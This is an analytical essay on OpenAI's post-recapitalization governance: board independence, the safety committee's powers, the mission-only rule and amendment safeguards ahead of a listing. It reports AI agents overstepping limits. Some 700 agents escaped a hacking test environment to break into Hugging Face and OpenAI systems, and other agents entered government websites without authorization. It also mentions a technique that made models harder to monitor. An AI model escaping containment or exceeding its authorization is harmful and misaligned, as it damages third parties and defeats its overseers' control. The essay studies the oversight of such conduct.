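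OpenAI could do this because paragraph 14 requires a number of directors rather than a share of the board. OpenAI can keep the promise and still reduce those directors' influence by adding people to both boards. The paragraph also does not specify how quickly OpenAI must refill the seat if Christiano leaves. His place as an observer at PBC meetings is even less secure, because the MOU guarantees that right only to the SSC's chair. Christiano's observer role is based only on OpenAI's own announcements.

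### Independence and training

Under paragraph 15, most of the PBC's directors must be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or a manager and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The directors decide whether they and their colleagues meet the second requirement, which applies "in the determination of the PBC Board".

In early September 2026 the PBC had nine directors and needed five of them to be independent. Altman is the only employee or manager among them, which leaves eight candidates. Not For Private Gain lists ties for five of the eight: Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. If each tie were disqualifying, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be left, two fewer than the PBC needs. To keep the promise, the board has to decide that at least two of those five are independent despite their business interests.

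The board could reasonably decide that some of these directors are independent. The two bankers are the easiest cases, if OpenAI's products are a small part of what their banks buy. OpenAI had already described Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent when the deal closed. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant", which seems too harsh for a condition that leaves the decision to the board. The condition itself is weak. Bonta could have required a fixed test, such as a limit on how much business a director's company does with OpenAI. Instead, to challenge a decision, he would have to show that the board's judgment was unreasonable or dishonest, and OpenAI has not had to publish the standard it uses.

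Paragraph 15 also covers only the PBC's board. The MOU has no independence requirement for the nonprofit's board as a whole, even though that board is meant to be in control. This makes little practical difference as long as the two boards have nearly the same members, but it would matter more if OpenAI ever separated them.

Paragraph 16 requires the PBC to have three committees made up entirely of independent directors, one each for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. This keeps Altman off the committees that handle pay and nominations. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who was on them.

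Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. Under paragraph 21, the training is meant to ensure that these directors' "duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". Training cannot ensure that, because Delaware law requires them, as PBC directors, to consider stockholders' interests on matters other than safety and security. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an officer of the company helps teach the nonprofit's directors how to stay independent of it. The training may still be useful if it teaches directors to notice which role they are in, but it does not help them when they notice a conflict and have no one else to hand the decision to.

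### Is the nonprofit's control illusory?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves the interests of its company. Public Citizen had already argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of what control the nonprofit formally held.

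OpenAI answered that the nonprofit's legal control was real. Its lawyers had told Bonta in May 2025 that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise", and Taylor repeated the point on the day the deal closed. Jennings said that the new structure required "primacy for safety and security", and she and Bonta both promised to keep watching the company. Those replies show that the nonprofit has the right to control the PBC, but Weissman had complained that it does not use such rights.

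Weissman went too far in saying that the nonprofit never had, because its board did fire Altman in 2023. Altman's quick return supports Weissman's conclusion better than his own argument does. The nonprofit is also further from management now, because to dismiss a chief executive, its board would have to persuade the PBC's directors to act, or replace enough of them first.

Some evidence of the kind Weissman wanted has since appeared. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to model releases and met no pushback. This shows a committee of the nonprofit affecting what the company does. But the SSC was using its own authority over safety, so his testimony is weak evidence of whether the nonprofit would ever use its power over the PBC's board.

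The public record on this power is thin. All seven people who were PBC directors at closing were still there in early September 2026, after a year that included a serious security incident. The lack of removals is only weak evidence that the power is ineffective, because a controlling owner often gets its way without removing anyone. Directors who know the owner can replace them have a reason to listen. That reason is weaker here because nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC board, so they would mostly be threatening to remove themselves.

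Taylor's testimony in the same trial partly supports the comparison with a corporate foundation. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's whole role. Still, he chairs both boards, and the two attorneys general had worked hardest to preserve the nonprofit's role in overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive of its own in early September.

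The Class N stock can also be seen as a takeover defense. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the chief effect of the power to appoint and remove is to strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The control would then be real rather than illusory, but it would protect the current directors from investors without making them more faithful to the mission.

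The attorneys general are the main check on that outcome. They can act against the nonprofit's directors for appointing PBC directors who undermine the mission, or for failing to remove them. The agreements do not define when the nonprofit must remove a director, so an attorney general would have to prove that keeping one breached the nonprofit directors' duty to the charity. The overlap between the boards could work against OpenAI, because courts usually give less deference to directors with a personal stake in the decision.

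## The safety committee and the rule that only the mission counts

The overlap between the two boards does the least harm on questions of safety and security. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission on these questions, so someone who sits on both boards has the same duty on each. The nonprofit also depends least on the PBC's board on these questions, because the SSC can act on its own authority.

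### From balancing to a single duty

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law normally requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It sets no weights for the three, so a careful board would comply whether it nearly always put the public benefit first or gave it much less weight.

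The mission-only rule ends this balancing for safety and security issues. The MOU with the California Attorney General describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a), under which the board runs a corporation except where the law or the certificate provides otherwise. Companies typically use that exception to give some of the board's power to someone else, but OpenAI's certificate uses it to limit what the board may consider.

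A stockholder could object that section 365 says directors "shall" balance, and that a certificate cannot waive a mandatory duty. OpenAI could answer that section 141(a) lets a certificate change the duties the corporation law imposes on a board, and that section 365 is part of that law. OpenAI's answer seems better, but Delaware's courts have decided very few cases about PBCs, and none appears to have settled this point.

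Critics had asked for a broader version of the rule. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate changed their default obligations, as the old company's operating agreement had done. The attorneys general obtained that change only for safety and security.

### A release decision under both standards

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

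Suppose the PBC's board faced a choice like this, with invented numbers. The finance staff expect a two-month delay to cost $1 billion in sales. The safety staff think the delay would cut the chance that the model breaks into someone else's systems from 2% to 1%. Under section 365, the directors could decide that the lower risk did not justify the loss to stockholders and release the model, or they could decide to wait. A court would probably uphold either decision. Under the mission-only rule, the directors cannot consider the stockholders' loss. If they think waiting would be better for humanity, they have to wait.

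| What the directors might weigh | Balancing under section 365 | Mission-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders' lost profits | Counts | Does not count |
| Customers who want the new model | Counts, if the decision materially affects them | Counts only as part of the benefit to humanity |
| Harm from unauthorized behavior | Counts, but profits can outweigh it | Counts, and profits cannot outweigh it |
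| A less careful competitor gaining ground | Counts | Counts if it affects the mission |
| Money for OpenAI's future research | Counts | Arguably counts as a means to the mission |

The last two rows show how commercial considerations can still affect a decision. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it needs enormous sums to pursue its mission. A director could reason that a delay would cost OpenAI funding, that less careful companies would then lead the field, and that humanity would be worse off. In that argument, money is a means to the mission, and the rule's wording does not clearly exclude it.

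The rule mainly constrains directors who would accept more danger to the public for the sake of investors' returns, and does much less to constrain those who sincerely believe that moving fast is good for humanity. Board minutes could record the same decision in both cases, so a breach would be hard to prove unless someone had written down that investors' returns were the reason.

The rule also covers only "the PBC Board", and boards make few of a company's safety decisions. OpenAI credited the GPT-6.1 Astra delay, for example, to its researchers' concerns, and Jain explained the delay. The 2019 operating agreement had put the mission first for the people running the business as well. The PBC's board could extend the rule to employees through company policy, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the board has done so.

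### What the committee can do

The SSC is older than the recapitalization. *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters, September 2024) reported that OpenAI was turning an existing committee into an independent one that could delay model launches over safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The other members when the recapitalization closed were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

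Paragraph 10 of the MOU bars only the committee's chair from sitting on the PBC's board. Unless the membership has changed again, three of the five members of the committee that oversees the PBC's safety practices (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the PBC's board. This overlap is less of a problem than it would be at another company, because the mission-only rule also covers the committee's decisions. But the rule cannot remove a director's personal interests, such as those D'Angelo has because his company is a major OpenAI customer.

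The MOU names Kolter as chair only at the moment the recapitalization closes. The nonprofit's board can later replace him with any of its directors who is not on the PBC's board.

The committee's two main powers, the approval right in paragraph 9 and the power to require safeguards in paragraph 11, have different effects when the committee does nothing. If the PBC needs approval before it releases a model, an unfinished review holds up the release, but if the committee only has the power to step in, the release can go ahead unless the committee acts.

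An approval right is much more useful to part-time directors, because the company has to bring them the evidence and wait. But the MOU provides for an "effective" approval right for the SSC, and it is unclear how strong that is. It could mean that the PBC may not act without the committee's consent, or that the company tells the committee its plans and treats a lack of objection as approval.

Paragraph 11 matters most when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, would allow a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The SSC can be stricter than the framework, but paragraph 11 does not require it to stop a model that fails the framework's tests.

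Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, so it did not reflect the new corporate structure or the power the attorneys general had negotiated for the SSC. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework.

Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, but he has no vote there. He also receives whatever the company regularly shares with the PBC's directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. The board therefore cannot exclude him from discussions of a safety problem. But his right to information covers only what the directors receive, so it does not help if managers keep a problem from the board or fail to recognize it.

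### An undefined phrase and two unpublished documents

The mission-only rule and the approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which neither the MOU nor any public statement by OpenAI defines. The MOU does say that the phrase includes "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members acting in that role, and Not For Private Gain treated this as part of the attorneys general's definition.

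On that reading, the committee can bring a subject under the mission-only rule by acting on it. If it reviewed a partnership because the partner might misuse a model, the PBC's directors could no longer weigh that danger against the partner's money. An assertive committee could therefore extend the rule to many subjects. If the committee were passive, the PBC's managers would decide which subjects were safety issues, and they would have little reason to define those broadly.

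The mission-only rule and the approval right may also differ in scope. The rule covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which could include almost anything the company does. The approval right refers to the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment". A contract to supply the military might raise safety issues for the whole enterprise without changing how OpenAI develops or deploys its models. In that case the PBC's directors would have to consider only the mission, but they might not need the SSC's approval.

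After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed the contract. The group also mentioned a report that the forthcoming Astra model used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is right, using the technique was surely a safety decision, because OpenAI relies on reading its models' reasoning to catch misbehavior. Under the mission-only rule, the directors could not accept weaker monitoring just to save stockholders money. OpenAI has not said whether the PBC's board or the SSC considered the technique.

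The unpublished board resolution of 2024 and the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC could settle much of this. The contract would presumably show which actions need approval, whether silence counts as consent, and what happens if the PBC goes ahead without approval. Bonta is entitled to a copy and may know the answers, but outsiders have to infer them from how the committee behaves.

### Kolter's testimony

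The best public evidence of that behavior is Kolter's testimony of May 12, 2026, in Musk's lawsuit. He said the two formal requests for delay met no pushback. He also described many other occasions when the committee asked for information or more data before its final review. Those requests also caused delays.

Kolter's mention of a "final review" is probably as informative as the two requests, because it suggests that the company normally brings a model to the committee before release and holds the release while the committee asks questions. That is close to a right of approval. Kolter spoke of requesting delays rather than ordering them, but a request carries more weight when the people making it can refuse to approve the release.

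Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. According to Lopatto and Field, who reported from the courtroom, he was counting the delays "so far", and the committee had held this authority since September 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the recapitalization. A request made that early would show that the SSC could influence the company when the nonprofit controlled the business directly, but not that it could do so under the new arrangement.

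The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. The company may accept the committee's judgment even when this hurts its business, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that did the business little harm. OpenAI was a defendant, and showing that the nonprofit had real power helped its case. Kolter was under oath, though, and nobody has publicly contradicted him. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, accepted the testimony and rated the company compliant with paragraph 11.

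### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

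In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC. It said it was also regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects. A week later it added that it would take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. It does not appear to have published what the SSC concluded.

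Much less is known about the committee's part before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. They fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The account does not mention the SSC.

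Not For Private Gain said the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It noted that on June 27 OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its answers to his questions revealed "significant security errors". OpenAI concedes much of this. It says some early signals should have triggered a faster response, but also that the models used previously unknown flaws to get around a test environment it had checked.

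The main uncertainty is therefore whether anyone told the SSC about those signals. If the leaders dealing with the problem in July did not learn how important the signals were, a committee of part-time directors probably did not either. Kolter's right to information would not have helped unless someone had told the PBC's board. California's lawsuit over the incident may eventually reveal who knew what.

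If the committee knew and let the tests continue, that would be a serious failure of judgment. If it did not know, the fault is in how information reaches it, and stronger powers alone would not have prevented the attack.

### Does the committee's power reach training and testing?

The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A power to halt releases can't stop such a model from doing harm, because it can do harm without being released. Whether the SSC could have intervened depends on what else its authority covers.

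The wording gives the committee a good argument for oversight. Paragraph 9 covers safety and security practices in "model development" as well as deployment, and training and testing are part of development. In its description of the new structure, OpenAI says the committee governs the safety and security practices "of all of OpenAI". OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, begins with how the company contains models during research, and it would be odd if the committee could review every later stage of that work but not research.

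The SSC's power to stop a training run or a test is less clear. Paragraph 11 lets it require "mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release of models". OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can do, and that ordering a stop to training is a different and more drastic power. The committee could reply that a pause in training is a mitigation measure, and often a milder one than blocking a finished product. The Delaware Department of Justice called the SSC "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues", which fits the committee's reading better. But the unpublished resolution and contract may define the committee's powers differently.

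The committee could at least have required better safeguards for internal tests. OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. An order to monitor all such tests would have fitted easily within paragraph 11, since it would not have required OpenAI to stop anything.

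Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the attack OpenAI had paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The company restarted that run on August 28. It also promised clearer internal rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. Knowing who made these decisions would show how far the SSC's authority extends, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee ordered the pause or approved the restart.

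OpenAI's published policies also treat internal work unevenly. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it calls for stopping development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European rules. Not For Private Gain called this a "watered-down version" that mostly covers models released to others. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the older framework remained in effect. But the newer framework carries a clearer legal penalty, since California can fine OpenAI for breaking it, and it covers the kind of testing that went wrong in July less fully.

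### Did OpenAI break the mission-only rule?

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. The evidence for that rating is thin. The rule applies to the PBC's board, and no public account shows that the board made any of the decisions that led to the attack. Employees chose how to run the tests and when to restart them. A company can also make bad safety decisions without its directors putting money first.

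A more plausible version of the complaint would rest on OpenAI's statement in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that looser controls had let its researchers work faster. If the PBC's directors had approved those looser controls so that OpenAI could ship products sooner and earn more for investors, they would have broken the rule. If they had approved them because they thought faster research would benefit humanity, their mistake would not have broken the rule. If they had never considered the matter, an attorney general would do better to argue that they had neglected their duty to oversee the company.

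The SSC's authority seems to apply at release, when the company brings it a finished model and waits for its decision. In the July incident, the danger came earlier, from a model that nobody was going to submit for release and in a test that employees could restart themselves.

### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The SSC's members are all part-time, and there is no public sign that anyone works for the committee full-time. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had announced no hires to help it oversee the PBC. Soon after the deal, Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's authors, worried that the members would lack the nerve to block a product worth billions. Without staff, they may also lack the information to judge when a product should be blocked.

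Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. Lopatto and Field reported that this group includes teams that evaluate models, run the Preparedness Framework and train models to act in line with human values. The committee can presumably question these employees, which gives it access to far more expertise than most boards have. But they work for the company the committee oversees, and their managers can decide what to pass on to the committee. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

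The nonprofit has a strong right to ask for more under paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to provide, without charge, the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore assign a small group of safety researchers to the SSC and have the PBC pay for them, although it would be wise to ensure that they no longer reported to PBC managers.

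Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this paragraph, because the nonprofit seemed short of staff. But the PBC would be in breach only if it had withheld something the nonprofit needed, and nobody has reported that it refused a request. It is more likely that the nonprofit's board has not asked for a dedicated staff, which may be poor oversight but would be the nonprofit's failure rather than the PBC's.

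Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge. He wrote that he hoped to contribute expertise "in a critical moment" and that the other members' seriousness encouraged him. He can judge evidence that a banker or a lawyer might have to take on trust. But he is one more part-time member and, like the others, depends on someone else to bring him that evidence.

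### The committee since September 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any formal action by the SSC since Christiano joined. It had a natural occasion to mention one when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The week before, it had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Beaumont's report on both decisions does not mention the committee. The committee may have been closely involved, since Kolter's testimony suggests that it often causes delays just by asking questions. But managers may also have made both decisions and told the committee afterward.

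In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed to the SSC in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the committee and two other bodies because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute.

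Whoever is right about the firings, the letter describes a risk to the SSC, which has no known staff of its own and so depends on employees willing to report bad news. The three researchers also asked OpenAI to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The SSC could probably use paragraph 11 to insist on the monitoring request. The SSC does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter.

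OpenAI took a step toward the promise about evaluators on November 16. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If they can take their findings directly to the SSC, the committee will have a source of information independent of the PBC's managers. However, OpenAI could end the program without breaking its MOU with Bonta, which does not require the company to keep the assessors.

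## What has to happen before the arrangement can be changed

OpenAI can amend most of the documents that contain its promises, so the promises in them last only until everyone whose consent is required agrees to a change. This will matter soon because OpenAI is preparing to go public, and companies usually rewrite their certificates of incorporation when they do.

### Delaware's default rules

Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, only the board can start the process of amending a certificate of incorporation. The directors adopt a resolution that sets out and recommends the new wording, and then the stockholders vote. The amendment passes if the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold.

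Holders of a class of stock also vote separately if the amendment would weaken the special rights of that class. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court limited this protection to rights attached to the class's own shares. The protection covers the nonprofit's right to appoint PBC directors, which comes with the Class N stock, but not the mission or the mission-only rule, which are instructions to directors and not rights attached to shares.

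If OpenAI's promises were internal terms protected only by these rules, the nonprofit could veto the loss of its right to appoint directors, but it would not have enough stock to stop the PBC from dropping its mission. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote before a PBC could drop its public benefit, but it repealed that rule in 2020, and a simple majority is now enough. The nonprofit held only 26% of the PBC's equity at closing, so the other stockholders could outvote it. Its only defense would be its power to appoint the PBC's board, which has to propose any amendment.

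### What the nonprofit can block

Paragraph 7 of the MOU with the California Attorney General adds to these defaults. The PBC needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to do any of six things:

- amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
- amend Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission and the mission-only rule;
- sell material assets or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which usually means a merger or sale that passes control to someone else;
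- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock with a vote on directors, apart from some issues of Class B common stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder more than other stockholders.

The approval right over Article III fills the largest gap in the default rules because it lets the nonprofit protect the mission however the other stockholders vote. According to Not For Private Gain, which called these approval rights "robust", OpenAI put them in Article IV of the PBC's certificate, so they are part of the company's own rules as well as conditions held by the regulators. The PBC cannot delete them without the nonprofit's agreement, because deleting them would itself hurt the nonprofit, as the Class N holder.

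The last item on the list covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which closes a known gap in Delaware law. A company can replace its certificate by merging with a shell company, and Delaware courts have held that a veto over amendments does not cover mergers unless its wording includes them. The veto over Article III, as quoted in the MOU, has no such wording. If the PBC tried to drop its mission through such a merger, the nonprofit might have to rely on the directors it had appointed to the PBC's board to stop it.

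Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, read the certificate as giving the nonprofit a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns even one share of Class N stock. Holders of other stock may also have votes, but the nonprofit's candidates win either way. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports that the PBC can issue 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The one share beyond 17,870,000,000 is probably the Class N share.

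Investors cannot end this arrangement by themselves. At OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, a supermajority of stockholders can remove the people who protect the company's mission, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They think its absence makes OpenAI riskier to invest in. They point to the firing of Altman in 2023, which nearly destroyed the company and may have made it less safe, since several safety-minded researchers later left. Their argument against making the nonprofit's control too hard to change is reasonable, but it rests on only two failures, Altman's firing and one at an ice cream company.

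Unilever overrode a decision by Ben & Jerry's independent directors without amending the brand's social mission, by using powers it already had. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let those directors protect the mission and kept control of finance and operations. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the license of the company's Israeli distributor, but in 2022 Unilever gave the distributor everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position because it appoints the PBC's whole board, but its approval rights are also limited to a list. The PBC could sign a partnership that gave another company much of the benefit of its technology, and it would need the nonprofit's written approval only if the deal amounted to a sale of material assets or a Deemed Liquidation Event.

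### What the attorney general hears about

The nonprofit can refuse a change, but the attorney general is only entitled to advance notice and would have to go to court to stop it.

Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the mission in the PBC's certificate, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock, or moving either headquarters out of California. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized the matching paragraph of its Statement as requiring advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which sounds broader than the list.

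If the PBC amended Article III without the nonprofit's approval, it would violate its own certificate, and a Delaware court could declare the amendment invalid. If the nonprofit approved the amendment but didn't notify the California attorney general, the amendment would probably still be valid under corporate law. The attorney general could claim a breach of the MOU, but he would have to persuade a judge to undo a change that had already taken effect.

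The notice requirement also covers fewer changes than the approval requirement. The most serious difference concerns the mission-only rule, which the PBC cannot delete without the nonprofit's approval because it is in Article III. But paragraph 19 requires notice only of a change to the "mission", and OpenAI could argue that the mission is the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, which would remain. On that reading, the two boards could remove the most important safety term in the certificate without giving 21 days' notice. The attorney general could still argue that this broke paragraph 8, which describes the rule as part of the certificate, but he might have to do so after the rule had been removed.

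### What three weeks' notice is worth

When the deal closed, Obsolete reported that the notice would let the attorneys general review a change before it took effect. Three weeks is a short time for such a review, given that Jennings's review of the recapitalization took more than a year.

Paragraph 20 requires the nonprofit's notice to include all the material facts that the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. A notice that omits any of them counts as never filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The attorney general can also demand further information, which OpenAI must provide promptly, but the MOU does not extend the period while he waits for it.

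He can hire experts of his choice to review a transaction that requires this notice, and the nonprofit has to pay his reasonable direct costs, including those of his own office. This helps a state office examine a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The same paragraph mentions the cost of "making the determination", which could suggest that he has the power to approve or reject the change. But the MOU does not give him that power anywhere else, and he would struggle to derive a veto from a clause about reimbursing costs.

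The notice gives the attorneys general the most leverage when OpenAI is in a hurry. A stock market listing would recreate some of the pressure that let them bargain in 2025. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious legal threats, and a state lawsuit a few weeks before the sale could lower the share price or delay the sale. If OpenAI made the same change a year after listing, with no sale pending, it would have much less reason to negotiate during the 21-day notice period.

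### Ending the MOU

Ending the MOU itself requires both parties' written consent under paragraph 27, so the attorney general could stop OpenAI from cancelling it before a listing.

This protects the written promises better than the arrangement they describe. The PBC could amend its certificate to contradict the MOU while the MOU remained in force. The attorney general could then claim a breach, provided that the relevant paragraph of the MOU was a continuing promise, but the new certificate would govern the company until a court intervened.

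The MOU has no separate rule for amendments, so under ordinary contract law the attorney general and the nonprofit could also agree to rewrite one paragraph and leave the rest. They would not have to announce the change.

The table shows the approvals and notices that apply to the main changes OpenAI might make. "Stockholders" means a vote of the PBC's stockholders.

| Change | Who must agree | Notice to California's attorney general |
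|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the PBC's mission | PBC board, stockholders, nonprofit | 21 days |
| Delete the mission-only rule | PBC board, stockholders, nonprofit | 21 days only if this changes the "mission" |
| Weaken Class N rights in the certificate | PBC board, stockholders, nonprofit | 21 days if the reduction is material |
| Sell material PBC assets | PBC board, nonprofit; stockholders for nearly all assets | 21 days if control changes |
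| Amend the PBC's governance guidelines | PBC board, nonprofit | None |
| Make other changes to the PBC's certificate | PBC board, stockholders | None |
| List the PBC's shares | PBC board | None for the listing itself |
| Give up the Class N stock | Nonprofit board | 21 days if this is a "change of control" |
| Change the nonprofit's own purpose | Nonprofit board | None |
| Change the SSC's authority | Nonprofit board | "Advance notice" of material changes |
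| Amend the SSC's contract with the PBC | Nonprofit and PBC | A copy of material amendments, "promptly" |
| End the MOU | Nonprofit and attorney general | He must sign |

### OpenAI's plans for a listing

Altman first spoke publicly of a stock market listing in the fall of 2025, calling it the "most likely path" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). OpenAI filed confidential papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026, but said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company.

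In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the expected date in the first half of 2027.

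Meanwhile OpenAI has been trying to raise more money privately. EconoTimes reported that the company had cut its target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more in September to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. New shares on those terms would be only about 1.6% of the company, so they would hardly dilute the nonprofit. But reluctant investors can ask for better terms, and some may ask for limits on the nonprofit's control.

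OpenAI does not appear to have announced what will happen to the Class N stock. It still describes the nonprofit as the only holder of special voting rights in the PBC, but that describes only the present structure. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive the listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes. The group also wanted the nonprofit to publish any written approvals of the listing. The group reported that the PBC had not amended its certificate since the recapitalization.

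A listing is not itself among the six actions that need the nonprofit's approval or the four that require notice. It still matters because a company normally replaces its whole certificate when it lists, and an old term survives only if the new text includes it. For example, Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, filed a rewritten certificate in Delaware and adopted new bylaws as its listing closed in June 2025. Circle (2025) reported these changes to the SEC as a material modification of stockholders' rights.

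OpenAI will have to publish its SEC filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The filing will normally include the proposed certificate, so outsiders should be able to check the Class N terms before the sale.

### An expiry date for the Class N votes

Suppose OpenAI lists in June 2027 and its new certificate provides that the Class N stock loses its special vote on directors after ten years. Investors often ask for such an expiry date when a founder controls a company through special shares. It might seem a mild compromise here, because the special vote would stay in place until 2037.

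This amendment would trigger every protection in the arrangement. Because it would hurt only the nonprofit, as the Class N holder, the nonprofit would have to approve it in writing and would get a separate class vote. It would also require 21 days' notice, because it would remove the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. OpenAI could hardly avoid giving notice by pointing to the ten-year delay, because paragraph 19 covers any amendment that "would remove" the right.

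If the nonprofit's board wanted to approve the new certificate on Friday, May 21, the attorney general would need a complete notice by 5 p.m. on Friday, April 30. A notice that arrived that evening would count as filed on Monday, May 3, and the board would have to wait until May 24. If the notice left out something material, such as an adviser's estimate of what control of OpenAI was worth, the 21-day notice period would not have started.

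The nonprofit's board would decide both its written approval and its class vote, so the two requirements provide only one safeguard. Six of the board's eleven directors could approve an amendment, and nine of the eleven also sit on the PBC board that would have proposed it. The other stockholders would also vote, but they would gain from the amendment. The attorney general would be the only outsider with both advance notice of the change and a reason to object.

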